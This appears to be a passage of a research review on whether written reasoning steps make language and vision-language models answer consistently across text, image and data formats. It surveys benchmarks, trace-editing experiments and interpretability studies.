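Strong models are stable partly because correct answers agree with each other. The counting problems in *CombEval* give an idea of how much this explains. If mistakes in the two wordings were independent, DeepSeek-V3.2 would have different outcomes on 32% of the pairs and gpt-5.5 on 12%, but the observed figures are 15% and 3.5%. Higher accuracy therefore predicts a large drop in differing outcomes from DeepSeek-V3.2 to gpt-5.5, and the actual drop is somewhat larger in proportion.

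The rise in error consistency from 0.53 to 0.71 may mean that gpt-5.5 also processes the two wordings more similarly, but it could be due to chance, since gpt-5.5's 3.5% amounts to only about ten pairs. Error consistency above zero also doesn't prove that a model extracts the same problem from both wordings, because some problems are harder than others however they are phrased, and this alone makes mistakes coincide.

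The case for written steps as a separate cause is weaker. QwQ-32B had the widest gap in the graph experiment, and Qwen3-32B ranged from 45% to 100% on circuits despite writing more than a thousand tokens each time, so steps alone were not enough to make results uniform. Steps might still have narrowed these gaps, but nobody can tell unless the models are also forced to answer the same problems without writing steps.

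Accuracy and steps are compatible explanations, since steps can make a model's answers more uniform by making them more accurate. It is still unclear whether steps also increase uniformity in other ways. A researcher could test this with the pairs in *CombEval* by collecting one open-weight model's forced answers and chain-of-thought answers to both wordings, then comparing the error consistency. If it is higher with steps, higher accuracy alone probably doesn't explain the greater uniformity.

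The current evidence suggests that strong models answer more uniformly mainly because they are more accurate, provided that they are accurate in every form. This condition matters because G1's extra training made it better at graph problems in the notation used in training, but also more sensitive to a change of notation.

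## The same problem as text and as an image: where written steps help and where they do not

Prose, matrices and code all reach the model as text tokens. In a vision-language model, an image encoder (a network that processes pixels) converts a picture into visual tokens, which are lists of numbers, and the language model receives these in place of words. A photograph of the greengrocer's stock list can hold the same items and counts as the CSV, but the model has to recover them from pixels. Images are a demanding test of uniformity because the content can stay the same while almost everything else about the input changes.

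The modality gap is a model's accuracy on text minus its accuracy on images, for the same questions. It combines two kinds of failure. Suppose a model reads an image correctly with probability c, then answers correctly with probability p after a correct reading and q after a faulty one. If its accuracy on the text is T, then

gap = (1 − c)(p − q) + (T − p)

The first term is the loss from reading, and the second is the loss from later work, which remains even when the model has read everything. With c = 0.90, p = 0.70, q = 0.40 and T = 0.95, the gap is 0.28, but perfect reading would recover only 0.03 of it. (This interpretation assumes that the images the model reads correctly contain questions of average difficulty.)

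### IsoBench and its scratchpad

*IsoBench* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) collected 1,887 problems in mathematics, science, graph algorithms and chess, each as an image and in at least one text form. Averaged over the four subjects, Claude 3 Opus scored 72.0% on text and 43.3% on images, a gap of 28.7 points. The gap was 18.7 points for GPT-4 Turbo and 14.9 for Gemini 1.0 Pro. These figures use a text form that suited the models, and other text forms could be harder than images. For example, GPT-4 Turbo solved 36.7% of maximum-flow problems from a picture of the network and 32.8% from its adjacency matrix.

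Fu and colleagues also noticed that answers to images were cursory. Some went straight to the answer even though the prompt asked for chain-of-thought.

To narrow the gap, they tried a method called IsoScratchPad. A first prompt asks the model to translate the image into text, and a second gives it only that text and the question. This makes transcription an explicit step and sets the look-back term to zero. Some of the results, in percent, were:

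| Task | Model | Image | Model's own transcription | Original text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum flow | GPT-4 Turbo | 36.7 | 52.3 | 56.3 |
| Maximum flow | Claude 3 Opus | 12.5 | 22.7 | 73.4 |
| Graph connectivity | Claude 3 Opus | 53.1 | 63.3 | 94.5 |
| Chemistry | Claude 3 Opus | 72.0 | 73.3 | 90.7 |
| Physics | Gemini 1.0 Pro | 61.3 | 76.0 | 69.3 |

Accuracy was higher with the scratchpad than with the image in all twelve combinations of task and model that Fu and colleagues tried, but usually lower than with the original text. Claude 3 Opus could evidently solve most of the flow problems, so its score of 22.7% with the scratchpad was probably due to faulty transcriptions. In a physics question about magnets, Claude gave the distance between them but left out their sizes, which the answer also depended on.

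Unexpectedly, Gemini scored higher on physics with its own descriptions than with the original human-written ones. The difference is only five questions out of 75, but it may have a real cause. When Fu and colleagues had GPT-4 draft descriptions for the benchmark, it often added reasoning and outside knowledge, so they wrote the descriptions by hand. A scratchpad can therefore raise accuracy because the model starts solving the problem there, as well as because it reads the picture.

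The same caveat applies to *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning* (2025), which separated description from reasoning on three sets of visual puzzles. Success rates rose by 11 to 13 percentage points. On Mini-ARC, a set of small grid puzzles, GPT-4o still solved only 20.13%, up from 8.05%.

### A step-by-step instruction inside the picture

The clearest evidence that written steps can narrow the gap comes from pictures of printed text. In *Reading, Not Thinking*, Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2026) rendered the GSM8K word problems as black text on a white background. They then added "Please think step-by-step." to the end of the text in the image and tested six open-weight models on all 1,319 questions. They also had the models transcribe the text, either copying it and solving the problem in a single reply, or copying it first and then solving the problem from the copy alone. The table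 shows accuracy in percent.

| Model | Text | Image | Image with instruction | Copy and solve in one reply | Solve from copy alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-8B | 78.0 | 42.5 | 70.6 | 73.9 | 87.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 93.6 | 30.7 | 87.0 | 56.9 | 94.8 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.5 | 95.6 | 94.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 95.1 | 94.9 | 95.1 | 66.4 | 96.1 |
| Pixtral-12B | 3.8 | 8.1 | 73.2 | 75.9 | 55.1 |
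| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 19.5 | 24.8 | 40.4 | 20.1 | 20.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 95.8 | 96.5 | not tested | 77.9 | 68.2 |

Of the six models that received the instruction, only InternVL3-8B and Qwen3-VL-8B started with a large gap between text and image accuracy. The instruction cut the gap from 35.5 points to 7.4 for InternVL3-8B and from 62.9 to 6.6 for Qwen3-VL-8B. InternVL3.5-8B and Qwen2.5-VL-32B already did as well on images as on text. Pixtral-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B did badly on both without the instruction, so their gains show that written steps help with arithmetic, but not that they narrow the gap between text and images. Pixtral's accuracy on images with the instruction was 69 points higher than its accuracy on text without it.

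Sun and colleagues conclude that most models can read the images but tend not to reason about them. Qwen3-VL-8B wrote an average of 617 characters when a problem was given as text and 32 when it was given as an image. In one problem, a hiker has covered 6 miles of a 12-mile trail in 2 hours and wants to average 4 miles per hour overall. Given the text, the model worked out that 6 miles and 1 hour remained, and correctly answered 6 miles per hour. Given the image, it wrote only a wrong answer, 12.

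Two further results support this account. When Sun and colleagues rendered 50 GSM8K problems in a handwriting font, Qwen3-VL-8B misread only 1.8% of the words but solved 48% of the problems. They also fine-tuned the model on its own correct solutions to text problems, paired with images of the same problems. Afterward, its average answer to an image grew from about 4 words to 110, and its accuracy on images rose from 30.7% to 92.7%. They acknowledge that the fine-tuning result does not fully establish causation, since the training may have changed other things too.

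Qwen3-VL-8B is therefore an extreme case of the uneven baseline, since much of its gap arises because, without the instruction, it writes steps for text but not for images. The wording of the prompts may have contributed, as every prompt told the model to put only the final answer inside a pair of tags, which a model could take as a request for the answer alone.

The explanation fits InternVL3-8B less well. It wrote about as much for GSM8K images as for text (142 words versus 131), yet its accuracy was 35 points lower on the images. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice knowledge questions, it often copied out the image before answering. If it did the same on GSM8K, many of the 142 words were transcription rather than calculation.

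The experiment also didn't test the text version with the instruction added. This probably matters little for Qwen3-VL-8B, which already wrote out its steps for text. But InternVL3-8B solved 87.9% of problems from its own copies, ten points more than from the original text. Better copying can't explain that, because a perfect copy would be identical to the original. The two-stage procedure must have changed something else about how the model answered. If InternVL3-8B can reach 87.9% on text with a favourable prompt, its remaining gap is closer to 17 points than 7.

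Asking a model to transcribe an image and solve the problem in the same reply can also lower accuracy. GPT-5.2 fell from 96.5% to 77.9%, and Qwen2.5-VL-32B fell from 94.9% to 66.4%. Both models already handled the images well, so the extra step was more likely to introduce errors than to fix them.

### Pictures in place of words

*TokenSwap* (Hua, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) takes questions from MMLU and replaces words such as "cards" or "gas tank" with generated pictures of the things they name, leaving the rest as text. The benchmark has 1,516 questions and 6,946 pictures. It includes a question only if a filtering model answered the text version correctly, failed when the replaced words were missing, and succeeded again when captions stood in for the pictures. Two people identified a sample of 213 pictures, choosing from four options for each, and got 92.0% and 89.2% right.

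All 42 models did worse with pictures than with text, by 4.2 to 47.4 percentage points. The average gap was 10.1 points for reasoning models and 25.5 for the others. Part of this difference reflects general ability, but reasoning models still had a smaller gap when Hua and colleagues divided it by accuracy on text. For example, Qwen3-VL-4B lost 26% of its text accuracy, while its reasoning version lost 12%.

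Chain-of-thought prompts did not reliably narrow the gap between text and pictures. Hua and colleagues tried them on three non-reasoning models, using the same prompt for both forms, a control that *Reading, Not Thinking* lacks. Accuracy rose in both forms, but the gap widened by about 3.2 points for Qwen3-VL-4B and narrowed by a similar amount for Qwen3-VL-8B. Adding solved examples did not reliably help either. The reasoning versions of these two models had gaps of about 11 and 12 points, compared with 18 and 21 for the ordinary versions under the standard prompt. Hua and colleagues infer that the smaller gaps come from training. That seems plausible, but the reasoning versions also write much longer traces, and the comparison doesn't separate the two effects.

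Two controls help locate the difficulty. When the researchers restored the original words and added blank white images of the same size, accuracy stayed within 1 point of the text score, so the extra visual tokens were not the problem. When they replaced each word with an image of the printed word, seven of nine models lost only 0.4 to 7.0 points. For those seven, most of the gap came from difficulty recognizing what the natural pictures showed.

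The chain-of-thought prompt told the models to solve the problem step by step, but it didn't tell them to name the pictures first. A templated prompt could have done so. This might help, because a question stayed in the benchmark only if the filtering model could solve it from captions, but the benefit would depend on how well each model names the pictures. *TokenSwap* is therefore good evidence against open chain-of-thought prompts as a remedy, but it doesn't test templated ones.

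### Pictures the model can already name

*Slow to See, Slow to Suppress* (Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick, 2026) did use a template that begins by naming what the picture shows. The paper tests conflicts between the prompt and what a model learned in training. The prompt might state that the Eiffel Tower is in Tokyo, then name the tower or show a photograph of it and ask where it is. The researchers counted how often models answered from memory ("France") instead of from the prompt ("Japan"). Their gap is the share of memory-based answers with images minus the share with text, so it doesn't measure accuracy.

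The test started with 37,970 pairs of a celebrity, building or artwork and a false statement about it. For each model, it kept only the pairs where the model could name the subject from the image and knew the true fact, which left more than 1,000 pairs per model. Failures to recognize the subject therefore can't explain much of the remaining difference. Most of the seven models still relied on memory over the false statement more often when they saw an image than when they read the subject's name. The most extreme was Gemma-3-12B, which gave a building's true country 2% of the time when the prompt named the building and 83% when it showed a picture. The larger Gemma-3-27B had little or no such bias.

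The chain-of-thought prompt asked for the name of the subject, then a few sentences of reasoning, then the answer. It included two solved examples, one that followed memory and one that followed the context. The researchers tested it on the questions with the largest gaps, and the shares of memory-based answers were:

| Model | Text, no steps | Image, no steps | Text, with steps | Image, with steps | Change in gap |
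|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 11.4% | 35.6% | 15.3% | 42.6% | +3.2 points |
| Gemma-3-12B | 4.5% | 31.7% | 15.2% | 31.1% | −11.3 points |
| Ministral-3-8B | 32.1% | 62.0% | 2.5% | 33.1% | +0.7 points |

For Ministral-3-8B, the steps lowered both shares by about 29 points and left the gap about the same. Gemma-3-12B became more uniform only because its answers to text moved towards memory, while its answers to images barely changed. This would look like an improvement if judged only by the size of the gap.

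If a model fills in the first field correctly, its trace begins with the same name whether the prompt contained text or a photograph. The answers can still differ, because the photograph remains in the context and the name doesn't determine which source the model should believe. Paraselli and colleagues attribute the original bias to timing inside the network. The model identifies a pictured subject later than a named one, too late for the conflicting statement to suppress the remembered fact.

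Written steps help more with a related delay when there is no conflict. *Too Late to Recall* (2025) found that 11 of 14 vision-language models were worse at recalling facts about pictured subjects than the language models they were built from were at recalling the same facts from text. Chain-of-thought prompts recovered some of the lost performance. Each of these questions has one right answer, and once the model has written the subject's name, it can look up the fact as it would for a text question. In the conflict experiment, the model must also choose between two answers, and the prompt doesn't tell it how.

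### Grids that cannot be read as text

Any prompt that begins with transcription depends on the model's ability to copy the picture. In *Can Vision-Language Models See Squares?*, Levental (2026) tested only copying. He drew each of fifteen 15-by-15 grids as two images, one with the characters "." and "#" and the other with white and black squares. The models had to write out the grid without using code. The F1 score below combines the share of cells reported as black that were black with the share of black cells that the model found.

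| Model | Characters | Squares |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 83.4% | 29.6% |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 84.0% | 39.2% |
| Gemini 3 Thinking | 62.8% | 28.7% |

The scores for squares are very low. Claude reported an average of 45 black cells when there were 60, and a rough calculation suggests that placing 45 cells at random would score about 25%. Gemini produced repeated L-shapes on the denser grids, whatever the picture showed. Even with characters, Claude got about 9% of cells wrong, or 21 per grid, which is too many errors for most puzzles that depend on exact positions.

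On a subset of three grids, printing a "0" or "1" inside each square brought Claude to 79.6%, Gemini to 85.7%, and ChatGPT to only 51.1%. Levental describes ChatGPT's result as worse than its result with plain squares, but his table gives about 39% for those. He ran each condition once, through the companies' websites, so the exact figures are uncertain. Still, all three models did much better with characters than with squares, which suggests that they locate marks much better when they can recognize them as text.

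A line-by-line prompt applied to the squares would therefore begin with a wrong grid, and later steps would build on it. Written steps can also introduce details that are not in the image. *Chain-of-Thought Degrades Visual Spatial Reasoning Capabilities of Multimodal LLMs* (Kancheti and Balasubramanian, 2026) tested 17 models on 13 spatial benchmarks and found that chain-of-thought prompts consistently lowered performance. Models described visual details even when given no image, apparently drawing them from the wording of the question.

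### Reading, skipped steps and later work

*Reading, Not Thinking* and *TokenSwap* both test Qwen3-VL-8B, so their results can be compared on the same model. Asking for written steps narrowed its gap by about 56 points on printed arithmetic problems but by only about 3 points on questions with pictures in place of words. These results are compatible because the model had different difficulties on the two tasks. On the arithmetic, it read the text well but skipped calculations it could do, so prompting for them helped greatly. On the other questions, it had trouble recognizing the pictures, which a general request to reason doesn't address. Those questions also required less calculation, and both the word and picture versions included the prompt.

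Transcription directly helps a model read an image, unlike a general request for steps, but only if the image contains something that words can capture. *Found but Not Read* (2026) tested questions about documents by adding text from a separate character-recognition program to the page images. This raised accuracy by 13 to 16 points, and an exact copy of the text roughly doubled the gain. On charts and figures, the extracted text made no difference or lowered accuracy. On a second, mostly graphical benchmark, the gains and losses nearly cancelled out, leaving a gain of 0.4 points.

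Correct transcription doesn't guarantee the same answer either. *Same Content, Different Answers* (2025) compared answers to text and to images of that text, using only questions that the models had transcribed correctly. Large inconsistencies remained, even when the models transcribed the image before answering. This loss arises after transcription, in the T − p term of the gap, and the remedy depends on its cause. If the model is skipping calculations, asking for steps can help. If it is weighing a photograph against a false statement, the steps may only make it easier to justify either answer.

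Researchers can separate these cases by asking the model for only a transcription, checking it against the known content, and computing the gap on the correctly transcribed questions. With Levental's squares, almost no grid would pass the check, so researchers could learn little about the model's reasoning from a wrong answer. In the experiment by Paraselli and colleagues, every case had passed a similar check, and most of the models still treated the two forms differently.

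## Experiments that alter the written steps or look inside the model

Researchers have tried to separate the effect of a trace's fixed template wording from the effect of its problem-specific content, which comparing answers across input forms can't do. They have edited the examples in a prompt, edited the model's own trace, trained models on traces from other problems, and measured activity inside the network. Most of these experiments use a single input form, so they give only indirect evidence about uniformity. But they measure how much an answer depends on the trace, and a shared trace can make answers more uniform only if the answers depend on it.

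### Editing the examples and the trace

In *Text and Patterns*, Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh (2022) changed one component at a time in the solved examples that come before a question. In one example, Shawn has 5 toys and gets 2 more from each parent, and the steps end with 5 + 4 = 9. The table shows how many GSM8K problems PaLM-62B, a Google model, solved after each change.

| Steps in the examples | Problems solved |
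|---|---|
| No steps | 10.1% |
| Ordinary steps | 27.4% |
| Decimals in place of whole numbers | 28.2% |
| Greek letters in place of numbers | 25.7% |
| Wrong equations, such as 5 + 3 = 7 | 24.4% |
| Unusual word order ("With 5 toys, Shawn started") | 23.2% |
| Words without equations | 21.5% |
| People and objects that don't match the example's question | 16.6% |
| Equations without words | 10.0% |

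Performance fell little when the examples contained letters in place of numbers, or wrong sums, so the numbers in the model's own working must have come from the new question. Examples with equations but no words worked no better than examples without steps. Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh conclude that the steps mainly show the model which items to copy into its answer, more than they teach it how to solve the problem. *Parrot Mind* gives a similar account, in which the question fills the slots in a template.

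The conclusion doesn't hold for every task. When the model had to judge whether a sentence about sport was plausible, examples with the wrong sport lowered accuracy from 93.7% to 46.0%, slightly worse than guessing. A worked word problem with a wrong sum still shows the method, but in the sports task the model has to infer from the examples that the player and the activity must belong to the same sport, and wrong examples contradict that rule.

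In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham, Chen and colleagues edited the model's own trace without changing the question. Their main model had 175 billion parameters and answered eight sets of multiple-choice questions, with 100 sampled traces per question. In one experiment, they cut each trace off after every sentence and asked the model for an answer each time. The answer with the full trace differed from the answer with no trace more than 60% of the time on AQuA's algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions.

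Next, the researchers inserted a mistake into the model's written steps and let it continue from there. In one problem, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four, so 7.2% of the population own at least four. After the researchers changed 24% to 20%, the model calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%. A summary score, which is higher when mistakes change the answer more often, was 0.52 for AQuA and 0.07 for the easiest science questions.

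The other two tests addressed wording more directly. Replacing the trace with rows of dots did not improve accuracy, as Wei and colleagues had also found. Rewording the trace made almost no difference. The model that did the rewording could not see the question, so it could not add hints. The researchers reworded only the beginning of a trace and let the original model write the rest, because the last sentences usually state the answer and any faithful rewording would keep it. For this model, the content of the steps therefore mattered much more than their phrasing.

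The differences between tasks probably matter more for uniformity. If a model would give the same answer without a trace, supplying the same trace for the CSV and the JSON can do little to make its answers agree. The 175-billion-parameter model already got 96% of the easiest science questions right without steps. Writing steps changed the answers of a smaller 13-billion-parameter model more often than those of the large one on seven of the eight sets. Answers can also depend on the trace without becoming much more accurate. On LogiQA, a set of logic questions, steps raised accuracy by only one percentage point, yet answers depended on the trace more than they did on any other set except AQuA.

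### Training on traces from other problems

In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch to find paths through 30-by-30 mazes. Each training example had a maze, a trace and a correct path. The trace listed the cells that A-star, a standard search algorithm, had examined on its way to the goal. In a second training set, the researchers swapped the traces, so each maze kept its own correct path but had the trace from a different maze.

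In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test with iGSM, a program that generates word problems about quantities such as the number of organs in a salt marsh. The program records how every quantity depends on the others, so a checker can verify each step of a trace. The models trained on problems with up to 15 operations. The table shows accuracy in percent.

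| Task | No traces in training | Correct traces | Swapped traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes | 10.0 | 79.9 | 83.3 |
| Word problems, up to 15 operations | 87.6 | 100.0 | 81.7 |
| Word problems, exactly 15 operations | 24.7 | 98.8 | 19.9 |
| Word problems, 20 operations | 18.0 | 83.3 | 16.5 |

In the mazes, irrelevant traces helped as much as correct ones. On another type of maze, the model with irrelevant traces solved 89.1%, compared with 56.2% for the model with correct ones. Irrelevant traces did not help in the word problems. Puduppully and colleagues stress that the model with swapped traces still solved 82% of problems like those in its training, but the model with no traces solved 88%. On harder problems, the model with swapped traces scored close to the 15% it could get by always answering zero.

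Nobody has established why the two tasks differ. Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that consistency matters more than meaning, because accuracy dropped when only some of the training traces were swapped and recovered when all of them were. The models may also have learned to use the extra tokens for calculations that the text doesn't show. Rows of dots didn't help in Lanham and colleagues' experiment, but their model had never trained on such rows.

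In the maze experiment, a trace from another maze contains no information about the maze in the prompt, so a model that answered from the trace alone could only guess. The models with swapped traces must have taken the walls and the goal from the original input. In the earlier decomposition, only the look-back term then matters. Such a model could write similar traces for two input forms and still give completely different answers.

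Puduppully and colleagues also damaged traces without removing their content, by shuffling the tokens of the opening sentences and leaving the later sentences intact. With the mildest shuffling, accuracy matched that of correct traces at every difficulty level, although the checker rejected every trace. With a stronger version, the model solved 74.9% of the 15-operation problems, three times as many as without traces. The shuffled traces still contained the names and numbers, and their final steps were readable. An invalid trace can therefore keep most of the relevant content, unlike a swapped trace, which has none of it.

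Even models trained only on correct traces sometimes reached the right answer through wrong steps. In the word problems, this happened in 0.5% of correct answers at 15 operations and 31.6% at 23. About half of the faulty traces at 23 operations had correct grammar and arithmetic and failed only when the checker compared them with the problem. Some of these faults are mild, since the checker rejects a step that uses the wrong quantity even when that quantity has the same value as the right one. Still, an experimenter has to compare the trace with the table to know whether a model transcribed it correctly, because a well-formed trace can misstate the table, and so can two traces that match.

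A model's habit of leaving out unnecessary quantities can come from its training data. The model was trained on correct traces that included only the quantities needed for the answer, and almost all of its own traces did the same. When the researchers trained another model on traces that calculated every quantity in the problem, its traces for 15-operation problems contained about 2.5 unnecessary quantities on average.

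### One trace given to seven models

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, moved intact traces between seven reasoning models. The models came from different developers and had between 20 and 70 billion parameters. Each model wrote a set of traces, then answered after reading each of the seven sets, including its own. This gave 49 pairings of trace writer and answering model.

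The questions came from ChaosNLI, a collection of sentence pairs on which people often disagree. In two of its three parts, MNLI and SNLI, the reader decides whether the first sentence makes the second true, makes it false, or leaves it undecided. In the third, the reader chooses the better of two explanations. A hundred people labelled each of roughly 4,600 items, so the researchers could compare a model's preferences with the whole spread of human answers as well as with the majority answer.

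They used three measures. Accuracy is the share of items on which the model's top option matches the standard answer. The Jensen-Shannon distance, the square root of the divergence, measures how far the model's distribution over the options lies from the human one. Spearman's rank correlation compares only the order of the options. For each measure, the researchers fitted the model

y_ij = μ + α_i + β_j + ε_ij

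where y_ij is the score of answering model i with traces from model j, μ is the overall average, α_i is the contribution of the answering model, β_j is that of the trace, and ε_ij is whatever remains. The share of the total variance due to each part on MNLI was as follows.

| Measure | Trace | Answering model | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 99.5% | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Distance from human answers | 8.7% | 83.3% | 8.1% |
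| Rank correlation with human answers | 13.1% | 71.1% | 15.7% |

Given the same traces, different models had nearly identical accuracy, but their distances from the human answers depended mostly on which model was answering. The other parts of ChaosNLI gave similar results.

The likely reason is that the traces end by stating an answer. If a trace concludes that the second sentence is undecided, every model would rank "undecided" first, even if it would have ranked another answer first without the trace. But the trace seldom ranks the remaining options, so each model would order "true" and "false" according to its own tendencies. Chen and colleagues found such explicit conclusions in the traces they inspected.

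Results from shortened traces support this explanation. The researchers divided each trace into ten parts and asked for an answer after each part. On MNLI, the trace accounted for 4.3% of the variance in accuracy at the halfway point, 38.3% after eight parts, 65.2% after nine and 99.5% at the end. Much of its influence on the top answer therefore comes from the last tenth of the text. A model can follow a stated conclusion without using any of the steps before it, so the 99.5% figure doesn't show that the argument in the trace determines the answer. Removing every sentence that states or implies the verdict could test whether it does. Chen and colleagues list such changes to the trace format as future work.

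The percentages also show how the variance is divided, not how large it is. When the seven models used their own traces, their accuracies on MNLI ranged from 60.9% to 68.9% and their distances from 0.072 to 0.083, so the answering model explains most of a small difference. Equal accuracy doesn't prove that the models gave the same answers to the same items, but a shared trace that contains an explicit verdict makes this very likely.

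Chen and colleagues computed the distributions by dividing the model's raw score for each option by the sum of the scores, instead of using the standard softmax to get probabilities. For scores of 30, 20 and 15, dividing by the sum gives 0.46, 0.31 and 0.23, while the softmax gives the first option more than 0.999. Adding 10 to every score doesn't change the softmax result, but dividing by the sum then gives 0.42, 0.32 and 0.26. Some of the differences between the models may therefore reflect the general level of their scores, which doesn't affect what they write.

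The researchers repeated the analysis with a softmax at a temperature of 10, which divides all scores by 10 first. The answering model still explained 77.1% of the variance in distance, and the trace 13.3%. This softmax removes the problem with the general level of the scores but still flattens the distribution greatly, to 0.63, 0.23 and 0.14 in the example. The rank correlation is the most convincing of the three results because it depends only on the order of the options, which no such conversion can change. It confirms that models with the same trace and top answer often rank the remaining options differently.

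How much that matters depends on the question. Two models that have read the same trace about the greengrocer's stock might both give apples a probability of 0.97, while one gives plums 0.02 and pears 0.01 and the other gives plums 0.005 and pears 0.025. They rank plums and pears in opposite orders, but the total variation distance between them is only 0.015. Nobody would notice the difference on a question with a single right answer, but when a question divides people, a good answer should also convey how probable the other options are.

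The study varies the model and keeps the input form fixed, so it doesn't measure uniformity across representations, but its method would transfer easily. A single model could write a trace for each form of the stock list (sentence, CSV and JSON), then answer each form after each trace. The distance between two forms after the same trace would estimate the look-back term. The traces would have to stop before the conclusion, because otherwise the experiment would mainly test whether the model can copy the word "apples".

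The study also measured accuracy without swapping traces. On SNLI, the seven models' accuracies ranged from 54.5% to 76.6% when they had to answer without a trace, and from 75.0% to 77.8% after they wrote their own. This narrowing, with each model writing its own text, looks more like convergence on the correct answer than the effect of a common template.

### A feature that triggers step-by-step work

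Editing text shows what a trace does to the answer, but not what a prompt does to the model before it writes anything. For that, researchers look at activations, the long lists of numbers that a network computes for each token at each layer. A single number in such a list usually takes part in many unrelated patterns, which makes it hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that translates the list into a different one and back again:

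z = φ(W₁h + b₁)

ĥ = W₂z + b₂

Here h is the original list of activations, z is the translation, ĥ is the reconstruction, and φ is a simple function applied to each entry. Training adjusts the matrices W₁ and W₂ and the constants b₁ and b₂ so that ĥ is close to h while nearly all entries of z are zero. The entries of z are called features. Because few are active at once, a feature often corresponds to something people can recognize.

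He, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models*, looked for features that respond to chain-of-thought prompts. They gave models 1,000 GSM8K questions with a direct prompt and with a step-by-step prompt, and selected the features whose average activity at the first generated token differed most between the two prompts. They then raised the activity of selected features under the direct prompt, at that first token only.

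In Llama-3.1-8B, raising one feature increased accuracy on GSM8K from 24.5% to 73.3%, close to the 79.3% that the model reached with the step-by-step prompt. Raising randomly chosen features gave only 26.1%. With the one feature raised, the model started to write out steps, and its average answer grew from 17 tokens to 83. Its most probable first token became "Let", as in "Let's", instead of a number or a dollar sign. The written steps presumably then produced much of the gain in accuracy, so the feature seems to act as a trigger for writing them.

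The researchers also tested whether the feature responds to particular wording. In Llama-3.1-8B, prompts to think carefully, explain the answer or solve the problem carefully also activated it, sometimes more strongly than the step-by-step prompt did. As a control, they asked the model to restate the problem in detailed steps, using words such as "First" and "Next" but no calculations, and then give the answer. The feature was even less active than under the direct prompt. He and colleagues infer that it tracks reasoning rather than formatting or length.

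The control is good evidence that the feature does more than detect a request for steps or a wordy answer. But the control also forbids calculation, so the feature could represent an expectation that working will follow, without taking part in the working. Other results support this reading. Among answers to the same kind of prompt, the feature's activity had almost no relation to whether the answer was correct. It was strongest early in the response and then faded. He and colleagues describe it as a sign that the model has entered a reasoning mode, not as a measure of how well it reasons.

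The feature is also less closely tied to the prompt than the steering experiment might suggest. Over 200 GSM8K questions, the correlation between the feature's peak activity and the type of prompt was only 0.14. Peak activity averaged 0.10 under the step-by-step prompt, with a standard deviation of 0.41, so it was probably near zero in most answers and high in a few. A model can apparently work through a problem without much activity in this feature.

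Suppressing features provides stronger evidence for a causal role. When the researchers suppressed 25 of them in Qwen3-4B under the step-by-step prompt, accuracy on GSM8K fell from 61.1% to 12.1%, while answers stayed about as long as before. This suggests that long text is of little use without the right internal activity. However, the researchers compared against random features only in the steering experiment, so suppressing any 25 active features might also lower accuracy somewhat.

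The wording control also bears on line-by-line prompts, because a restatement in order, followed by an answer without calculation, is essentially a transcription. If the result holds more widely, "read the input line by line, then answer" may not put a model into the same state as "let's think step by step". The line-by-line prompt could still help by getting the model to copy the input into a common form, as the transcription account predicts, but this would differ from getting it to calculate. A researcher could test this by measuring the same feature under both prompts, with the stock list in several forms.

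### Whether internal states depend on the format

On the favourable account of uniformity, a model extracts the same knowledge from every form of a problem. If so, its activations should at some point represent the content independently of the format. Martorell (*From Text to Space*, 2025) tested this with a simple game in which an agent moves towards a goal on a 5-by-5 grid. He described the grid in six ways: two with coordinates (JSON and chess notation), two as drawings made of symbols or words, and two in prose.

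The model replied only with a direction, so the test involved no written steps. Llama-3.1-8B reached the goal in 66% of trials with JSON. Its best result outside the coordinate formats was 30%, with the symbol drawing. The largest model, with 90 billion parameters, reached 98% with JSON.

Martorell then trained linear probes on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B. A linear probe is a weighted sum of activations, fitted to predict something about the input, in this case the positions of the agent and the goal. Probes succeeded in every format, so the model did represent the grid. But a probe trained on one format mostly failed on the others. It did better on the other format of the same kind, such as chess notation for a probe trained on JSON, and transfer was better at the last layer than on average. Even at the last layer, only the probes tested on their own format were significantly better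 than chance.

Much of the model's representation of the grid is therefore specific to the format, though the probe results may exaggerate this. If a format shifts all activations by the same constant, a probe trained on another format will be off by a fixed amount everywhere, even if it has found the right pattern. Subtracting each format's average activation before testing would remove this error. Martorell also reports individual units, mainly in the middle layers, that tracked the agent's position in all six formats. Some of these were also active on unrelated spatial questions. The evidence is consistent with a small shared representation alongside larger format-specific ones.

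Tables might be easier, since Markdown and HTML keep the cells in the same order and differ mainly in the markup around them. *A Closer Look into LLMs for Table Understanding* (Wang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) examined attention in 16 models over 2,000 questions about tables. The models typically spread their attention over the whole table in the early layers and concentrated on the relevant cells in the middle layers. Early-layer attention was more dispersed for HTML tables than for Markdown tables.

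Even if the early layers differ, the model could still form a common representation deeper in the network. Attention can't establish that it does, because attention shows which tokens the model draws on but not what it computes from them. The model could attend to the same cell in two formats and still have different activations there. Testing for a common representation would require comparing the activations themselves, as Martorell did.

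Wang and colleagues found that chain-of-thought prompts increased models' attention to the table. The models evidently don't work from the written steps alone, so the table's format can still affect them as they write. When the researchers blocked attention to the table in the first or second quarter of the layers, accuracy fell by 44 to 65 percentage points. Blocking it in the last quarter had little effect on Llama models but a severe effect on Qwen models. How long the original format can influence an answer may therefore differ between model families.

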